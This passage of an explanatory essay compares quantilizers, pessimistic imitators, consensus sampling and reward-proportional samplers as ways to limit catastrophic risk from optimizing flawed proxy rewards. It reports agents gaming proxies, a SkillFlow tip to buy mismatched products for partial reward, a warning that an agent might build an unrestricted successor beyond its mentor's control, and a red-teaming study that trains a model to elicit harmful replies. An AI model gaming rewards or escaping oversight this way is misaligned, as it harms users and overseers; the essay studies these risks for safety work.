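The imitator ranks its models of the people by how probable they are, given the data. It keeps a model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability, the imitator asks a person to choose.

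In this invented example, three models remain and are equally probable:

| | Routine action | Clever action | Dangerous action | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% | 0% | |
| Model B | 70% | 29% | 1% | |
| Model C | 90% | 8% | 2% | |
| Average | 80% | 19% | 1% | |
| Minimum | 70% | 8% | 0% | 22% |

Suppose the dangerous action has the highest proxy reward. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would take it every time if it started from the average, but never if it started from the minimum. If model A is correct, people never take it either.

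The guarantee depends on the correct model staying in the set. It stays there at every step with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the model's prior probability. The minimum is then never higher than the people's own probability. So if a rule makes a plan at most 1/q times as likely as the pessimistic imitator does, it also makes the plan at most 1/q times as likely as the people do, and the original bound, γ(catastrophe)/q, holds again. A tilted sampler's bound also holds again for the same reason, if designers can still cap its density ratio. Cohen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for KL caps.

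The drawback is that the system sometimes asks for help instead of acting, and the chance that this happens at least once grows with the number of steps. Over 100 steps like the one in the table, the pessimistic imitator would have only about a 1 in 60 billion chance (0.78^100) of finishing without asking for help. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that chance by a factor of 100 at most, so it would almost certainly have to ask too.

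The imitator therefore has to learn quickly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if you cube the probability of asking for help at each step and add up the cubes over all time, the expected total is finite, so requests become rarer. In a toy simulation, the imitator recommended restaurants to a travel agency's clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. It chose among about half a million models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average and never lost a client. The proof guarantees much less about how quickly requests become rarer, since with the simulation's settings and equal prior probabilities, its limit on the expected sum of cubes is about 2 × 10^50.

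The correct model also has to be among those the imitator considers, and α has to suit a prior probability that designers can only estimate. The exact method takes too much computation to use in practice. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with a group of separately trained models, but are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. They also accept that, as with quantilizers, staying close to human behavior limits how far a system can surpass people.

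### Later methods based on disagreement and novelty

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give a practical method with a similar idea. Designers supply several models and a number s of them that they believe to be safe, without having to know which. The method draws a candidate output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it)/(average of all of them)

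If the method rejects R candidates in a row, it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. With s = 1, the three models in the table would accept 78% of candidates, so with R = 3 the method would give no answer about 1% of the time and would never choose the dangerous action.

Real language models may agree much less, which would lead to frequent refusals. The guarantee also depends on models that are safe to begin with, and it covers one prompt at a time.

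Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, turn the uncertainty about new events to the designers' advantage. Their agent maximizes reward, and the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows rewards as low as −L. When a simple event happens for the first time, the agent can't rule out that every later reward will be −L. If it gives this a probability of p, its expected average reward is at most

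1 − (L + 1)p

which falls to −1 once p reaches 2/(L + 1). At that threshold, a trusted mentor takes over. With L at one million, a two-in-a-million chance of disaster is enough.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the optimizing part of the agent never brings about a given simple event before a mentor has. L has to double for each extra bit in the event's description. To learn, the agent also hands control to a mentor at random, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000. It eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor.

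This agent isn't computable either, and it avoids good new events as well as bad ones. If an outcome takes more skill than any mentor has, the agent won't reach it. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without these restrictions, and that a mentor who took over the original agent could be unable to stop the successor.

### How risk compounds

Even with a perfect γ, a low bound on the risk of each decision can allow a high total risk over many decisions. A quantilizer with a 1% risk on each of 100 independent draws causes at least one catastrophe with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To keep the total near 1%, each draw could carry a risk of only about 0.01%. In the running example, that is the risk of γ itself, so the designers would have to sample from γ without any selection.

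Harm that builds up over several decisions can grow much faster. Suppose a catastrophe takes five unusual choices in a row, and people independently make each one 1% of the time. People then cause the catastrophe once in 10 billion attempts. If each of those choices has the highest proxy reward at its step, a quantilizer that applies q = 0.01 at every step makes all five on every attempt.

In general, quantilizing each of n decisions can make a sequence (1/q)^n times as likely as it is under γ. With q = 0.01 and n = 100, the factor is 10^200. To keep the factor to 100 over 100 decisions, q would have to be about 0.955, so the system could discard only the worst 4.5% of γ at each step.

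Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total KL divergence instead of the divergence per token, because language models make long sequences of small choices. A budget of 20 nats averages less than 0.1 nats per token over a 256-token transcript, yet it was enough to make the teacher give empty replies. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent as in the shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20.

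A designer could instead quantilize once, over complete sequences. The largest density ratio is then 1/q however long the sequence is, and the five-step catastrophe has a probability of at most one in 100 million. But selection helps less as sequences get longer. Suppose a system plays 100 independent games, each of which γ wins half the time. The best 1% of sequences average about 63 wins. Over 10,000 games, the best 1% of sequences average only about 51.3% wins, which is barely better than imitation. Quantilizing each game separately with q = 0.5 would win every game, but the worst-case factor over n games would be 2^n.

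This tension helps explain why, as MIRI reports, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Taylor's way out is to assume that costs add up across games and that the cost of each game depends only on what happens in it. The cost bound then applies to each game separately, and adding up the bounds gives

total expected cost ≤ (1/q) × (total expected cost under γ)

The factor is again 1/q instead of (1/q)^n. The assumption fits harms that a single decision can cause, such as sending a fraudulent payment. It excludes the five-step catastrophe, in which each step is harmless without the others.

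### Quantilal control

Separate games are a poor model of most work because one decision affects the options for the next. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended quantilization to Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among states and the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and action. The resulting policy is called quantilal.

The reference is now a policy γ, a rule for choosing actions in each state. The agent knows the reward of every state, but each state may also carry a hidden penalty, which is never negative and averages at most η under γ. The quantilal policy has the best worst-case result over all such penalties. Let v_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. The quantilal policy maximizes

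(average reward under π) − η × (largest value of v_π(s)/v_γ(s) over all states s)

Taylor's guarantee for a single plan also multiplies the average error by the largest density ratio. Here the ratio compares time spent in states instead of the probabilities of complete histories, so it doesn't have to grow exponentially with the number of steps. If γ spends 0.1% of its time in a harmful state and the largest ratio is 20, the agent spends at most 2% of its time there. *Correlated Proxies* uses a similar comparison in its chi-squared penalty on visited states, but penalizes the average ratio instead of the largest.

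An agent can't just sample from the best states under γ, because it may have no way of reaching them in the right proportions. Kosoy showed that linear programming solves this problem in time polynomial in the size of its description. The policy can depend only on the current state, as an ordinary optimal policy can, but it may need to choose at random. The method requires a known environment and a known reference policy, so an imitator's errors matter as much as before.

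The hidden penalty depends only on the state, which is this method's version of cost independence. Designers could cover the five-step catastrophe by having the state record how many of the five choices the agent has made. But the state would have to record the whole history to cover every combination. The ratio v_π(s)/v_γ(s) then becomes the density ratio of complete histories, and the method again has to choose among whole sequences under one shared limit.

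A small share of time can also carry a large risk. Two percent of 1,000 equally weighted steps is 20 visits, and even one may be unacceptable. If a single visit is catastrophic, the state should permanently record that it happened.

### Choosing a plan once or step by step

Choosing whole sequences isn't always safer. Suppose a system makes 100 independent decisions, each among the 10,000 plans of the running example. A sequence's reward is the sum of its 100 rewards, and the system continues even after a catastrophe. The table uses the original γ, without an imitator's errors.

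| Rule | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Average proxy reward per decision |
|---|---|---|
| γ alone | 1.0% | 0.76 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01, each decision | 63% | 5.95 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01, whole sequence | 99.5% | 1.7 |
| Tilted sampler, each decision | 73% | 3.6 |
| Tilted sampler, whole sequence | 2.3% | 0.79 |
| Proportional sampler, each decision | over 99.9% | 31.8 |
| Proportional sampler, whole sequence | 37% | 0.64 |

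The whole-sequence quantilizer is both riskier and less rewarding than the one that chooses step by step. About 1% of γ's sequences contain a catastrophe, and each catastrophe adds 100 to the total, so these sequences fill nearly all of the top 1%. The bound still holds, but it is 99.5%, because γ's risk over 100 decisions is about 1% and the bound divides that risk by q. A whole-sequence quantilizer therefore needs a γ that is safe over the whole sequence. If γ's risk were one in a million per decision, the bound would be 1%.

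The two samplers look much safer when they choose whole sequences, but only because reward then has little influence on their choices. Sampling a sequence in proportion to a sum of rewards is equivalent to picking one of the 100 decisions at random, using the reward for that decision, and ignoring it for the other 99. The tilted sampler makes those 99 decisions by following γ. The proportional sampler makes them uniformly at random, so about 90% of them are idle.

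This protection disappears if rewards multiply. Suppose each decision's reward is the probability that one stage of a project succeeds, and the plan's reward is the probability that every stage does. If the stages are independent, sampling whole plans in proportion to reward gives the same distribution over plans as sampling each stage separately, so the risk fully compounds across stages. Building the plan in steps with a GFlowNet doesn't avoid this, because it still samples each finished plan with probability R(x)/Z.

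In a changing environment, a whole plan has to specify in advance how the system will respond to whatever happens. If the system instead draws a new plan each morning, it makes 365 draws a year. With a 1% chance of catastrophe per draw, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that year is about 97%.

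## What experiments have tested

Researchers have mainly tested whether quantilizers avoid gaming a flawed reward and whether proportional samplers find many good answers, so there is little evidence on which method causes harm more often.

### Quantilizers in three simulated games

In 2019 Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks in which the proxy reward differed from the true one. People supplied the demonstrations by playing the games.

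| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | −1 for every step until the car finishes | 901 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Time before falling plus distance covered | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

Reinforcement learning agents that maximized the proxies gamed all three. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball where it could bounce forever.

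To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the human games by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a network to imitate them. The results cover q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five runs of each. Quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizer on all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than an imitator trained on all the human games, but larger values of q made little difference. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

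In theory, the best results should have come in Video Pinball, the only one of the three tasks where the proxy never underrates a game and the cost bound therefore applies. The best result came in Hopper instead, and one likely reason is a shortage of data, since the top 1% of 380 games is about four games. In Hopper, the network predicted whether a person would push each joint forwards, backwards or not at all, and the robot applied the average of those predictions. The average is usually a partial push, which the people's controls didn't allow. A true quantilizer never takes an action that has zero probability under γ, so the cost bound doesn't cover the Hopper system.

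Carey measured average reward but not how often rare disasters occurred. The closest later tests on language models are the best-of-n experiments described earlier, which mostly measured accuracy. The experiment in which a Mixtral agent learned to stay silent tested a KL budget, not a quantilizer.

### Language models trained to match a reward

Researchers have applied proportional sampling to language models much more widely. In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics and programming problems. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write prompts that draw harmful replies from other models, so that developers can find and fix the weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues trained SkillFlow, which directs another model through tasks such as online shopping.

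In the table, p(x) is the probability of output x under the model before this training, r and R are task rewards, and T(x) is a classifier's rating of how harmful the replies to prompt x are.

| Study | Target, up to a constant | Settings | Reference model in target? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | p(x) × e^(βr(x)) | β = 15 | Yes | Accuracy and variety |
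| Lee and colleagues | p(x)^b × T(x)^a | a from 1 to 100 in one experiment | Yes | Successful attacks and variety |
| Zhang and colleagues | (R(x) + ε)^β | β = 1, ε = 0.1 | No, but training adds a small KL penalty | Accuracy, variety and cost |

None of the three studies compared the reward used in training with a separate measure of what people wanted, so none could detect reward hacking systematically. None tested a sampler entirely without an anchor. SkillFlow came closest, but it started from a pretrained model, and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 pulled it towards a reference model.

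#### FlowRL

With a 32-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO, another standard reward-maximizing method. When a language model rated the variety of the solutions, FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO. On one benchmark, however, a smaller model scored 54.5% when trained with FlowRL and 64.5% when trained with GRPO.

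FlowRL's target is the reward-tilted distribution that a KL penalty of strength 1/β produces. GRPO, as Zhu and colleagues write it, also includes a KL penalty, so FlowRL's advantage probably comes from the strength of the penalty or the training method rather than from a new kind of target.

The target is also close to a quantilizer. Training compares eight answers at a time, subtracting their average reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If four answers are right and earn 1, and four are wrong and earn 0, the adjusted rewards are 1 and −1. With β = 15, the target makes a right answer e^30, or about ten trillion, times as likely as a wrong one that had the same probability before training. The target therefore gives wrong answers almost no probability and keeps the right ones in their original proportions, much as a quantilizer with q = γ(success) would.

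The loss that FlowRL actually uses changes this picture. Long answers made training unstable, so Zhu and colleagues divided the logarithm of each answer's probability by its length. If the loss reached zero with fixed rewards, an answer of L tokens would satisfy

ln(π(x)/p(x)) = L × (βr(x) − ln Z)

Under the length-adjusted loss, the logarithm of the density ratio is proportional to length. Suppose the original model solves a problem 10% of the time, 9% with 100-token answers and 1% with 1,000-token answers. Keeping only right answers would make each of them ten times as likely. The length-adjusted loss would make the short ones about 1.6 times as likely and the long ones about 86 times as likely, so long answers would rise from 10% to 86% of successes. The probability of an equally long harmful plan that passed the test would rise by the same factor, and the limit of 1/γ(success) would no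 longer hold.

#### Red-teaming

The red-teaming study was designed to elicit harmful outputs, so its success rate isn't evidence that proportional sampling is unsafe. But the study comes close to comparing the two rules. Lee and colleagues first trained a GFlowNet to attack Gemma-2b-it, a small chat model, and 11.6% of the GFlowNet's prompts succeeded. They then took the prompts it had produced during training, kept those that scored above fixed thresholds for harmfulness and natural wording, and trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them. This copy's prompts succeeded 85.2% of the time.

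The second stage closely resembles Carey's method of imitating the best-scoring examples. It selected far more effectively than proportional sampling alone, as one would expect from Taylor's optimality theorem. But the examples came from the GFlowNet rather than a trusted distribution, so the 1/q bound doesn't apply.

REINFORCE, a simple reward-maximizing method, succeeded 98.5% of the time by repeating nearly the same prompt. That prompt worked on only one of ten other models, while the varied prompts from the two-stage method worked on all ten, between 23% and 77% of the time. After the researchers trained Gemma to refuse the varied prompts, prompts from the same attacker succeeded only about 4% of the time. Proportional sampling may be more useful for finding a system's dangerous outputs than for choosing what it should do.

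The same classifier supplied the reward and judged the final attacks, so a prompt that fooled it would count as a success. Lee and colleagues warn that putting much more weight on the classifier's score would probably lead the attacker to unnatural text with spuriously high scores. The reference model guards against this, but it also gives short texts much higher probabilities. In one comparison, three grammatical prompts had almost the same harmfulness score, yet the target distribution made the shortest more than 10^24 times as likely as either of the others for this reason.

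#### SkillFlow

If rewards run from 0 to 1, SkillFlow's stated target gives a fully successful sequence of actions a weight of 1.1 and a failed one a weight of 0.1, so the system should choose the successful one only 11 times as often. On a set of simulated household tasks, SkillFlow succeeded 96% of the time. Exact proportional sampling with pass-or-fail rewards would reach that rate only if about 69% of all possible action sequences succeeded. That seems unlikely, since the untrained model succeeded only 48% of the time. Much of SkillFlow's success must come from something other than its target, such as what the model had already learned.

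The loss also averages the log probability of each action over its tokens, so it doesn't use the system's probability of taking that action. If every token has a probability of 1/2, a 10-token action and a 20-token action count as equally likely in the loss, but the system takes the shorter one 1,024 times as often.

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples looks like reward hacking. During training, the system builds a library of short written tips. One tip for the shopping task is to buy a product even when none of its options match the customer's request, because a partial match earns a reward between 0.03 and 0.75, while going back to search had always ended with zero. Most customers would rather receive nothing than the wrong item. Zhang and colleagues present the tip as a benefit of proportional sampling, which keeps the system trying low-reward strategies long enough to learn from them.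 They may be right about learning, but their argument also implies that variety can help a system discover flaws in its reward.

### Do trained samplers reach their targets?

A bound calculated for an ideal sampler gives no guarantee if the trained network samples from a different distribution. SkillFlow's average loss fell from 0.83 to 0.05 by the end of training. The loss is the squared error per step, so over a typical sequence of 7.6 steps the remaining error is about 7.6 × √0.05 = 1.7 nats, a factor of about 5. That is large compared with the factor of 11 by which success and failure should differ.

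On simpler tasks, researchers can calculate the right answer and compare the sampler's results with it. Malek, Laajil and colleagues (2026), in *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets*, used a chain of 100 states in which the sampler can stop or move on at each state. Stopping at the first or last state earns 101, and stopping anywhere else earns 1. The total reward is 300, so a correct sampler stops at the first state 101/300, or 34%, of the time. An untrained sampler that moves on with probability 1/2 almost never reaches the far end, and training makes this worse by teaching it to stop at the reward it has already found. Under standard training, the sampler discovered the last state only after about 190,000 attempts and had not converged after 200,000.

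If the first state were catastrophic and the last harmless, a sampler that had learned about every state except the last would cause a catastrophe about 51% of the time (101/199) instead of 34%.

Malek and colleagues found similar failures on larger problems. In one, a network had to write balanced sequences of brackets. After standard training, the total probability of complete, valid sequences was off by 0.92 to 0.99 (the maximum possible error is 1) at four of the five lengths tested. At the shortest length, 16,000 draws contained only about 23 of the 1,430 valid sequences. At the next length up, however, the error was only 0.01, so success on one problem is a poor guide to success on a similar one.

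On two-dimensional grids with high rewards near the four corners, standard training got stuck around the first corner it found. The sizes of the reported errors suggest that they are averages over the cells. If so, about 75% of the probability was in the wrong place on every such grid, as one would expect from a sampler that had found only one of the four corners.

To fix this, Malek and colleagues trained a second network to find cases where the first still had a high loss, and used those cases as extra training data. On the same grids, this reduced the misplaced probability to between about 3% and 7%. It also reduced the error on bracket sequences to 0.05 or less at every length. These are large improvements, but even 3% would be too much for a safety guarantee. In the worst case, all of that 3% would fall on catastrophic plans, and a sampler with an ideal risk of 1% would have a real risk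 of 4%.

Malek and colleagues tested small synthetic and biological problems, where the models started with far less information about good answers than a pretrained language model has. But a pretrained model can still have trouble learning when rewards are rare. The red-teaming GFlowNet did well against models without safety training, but its success rate dropped sharply against models trained to refuse. Lee and colleagues suspect that successful attacks were too rare for it to learn from.

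Training error affects any quantilizer that a network has to learn, including Carey's. Designers can avoid it by leaving the reference model unchanged and selecting among its outputs, as best-of-n and rejection sampling do. A plain proportional sampler has no reference model to draw from, so if there are too many plans to list, it has to rely on training or another approximate method.

### A direct comparison that someone could run

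Carey compared quantilizers with imitation and maximization. Zhu et al., Lee et al. and Zhang et al. compared reward matching with other training methods, mostly reward maximization. None of these studies compared a quantilizer with a proportional sampler at the same average proxy reward.

Such an experiment could be small. If a plan consists of four steps, each chosen from 20 actions in a simulated building, there are 20^4 = 160,000 possible plans, few enough for a computer to calculate every probability exactly. The researchers could train a language model on a careful operator's records and use it as γ. They would pick one harmless but forbidden action, such as switching off a simulated alarm, make sure it appears in about 1 in 10,000 of γ's plans, and give it a large bonus in the proxy reward. They would then adjust each rule until all had the same average proxy reward, and compare how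 often each chose a plan with the forbidden action.

The level at which they match the rewards matters. Applying the same procedure to the running example with 10,000 plans gives these results, with each sampler followed by a quantilizer that has the same average proxy reward:

| Rule | Average proxy reward | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of an excellent plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional sampler | 31.8 | 30.8% | 14% |
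| Quantilizer, q = 0.000355 | 31.8 | 28.2% | 72% |
| Proportional sampler, reward exponent 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5% | 5% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.104 | 3.0 | 0.10% | 48% |
| Tilted sampler, γ(x)R(x) | 3.6 | 1.3% | 33% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.082 | 3.6 | 0.12% | 61% |

When both rules average a reward of 31.8, they are almost equally dangerous, because no harmless plan scores above 5 and any rule must often choose catastrophic plans to reach that average. When both average 3.0, the proportional sampler causes about 26 times as many catastrophes as the quantilizer. Researchers should therefore compare the rules at an equal average reward that harmless plans can reach, and count useful plans as well as harmful ones.

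They could then test the effects calculated earlier by keeping each rule's settings fixed and changing one thing at a time:

- **Make the operator more careful.** If the forbidden action becomes ten times rarer under γ, only the plain proportional sampler should choose it as often as before.
- **Increase the false bonus.** Only the quantilizer should be unaffected, provided those plans were already at the top of its ranking.
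- **Add equivalent versions of the forbidden action.** If their total probability under γ stays the same, only the plain proportional sampler should become more dangerous.
- **Replace γ with an imitator trained on fewer records.** If the imitator overestimates how often the operator takes the forbidden action, only the plain proportional sampler's risk should stay the same.

After these exact calculations, the researchers could train a GFlowNet on the same task and measure how much risk the training error adds. They would have to estimate the GFlowNet's risk by counting harmful plans in a sample. With 10,000 draws, they could easily tell a risk of 2.5% from one of 0.1%, since they would expect about 250 harmful plans rather than 10. Much smaller risks would need more draws, because even if none of the 10,000 plans were harmful, the true risk could be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.
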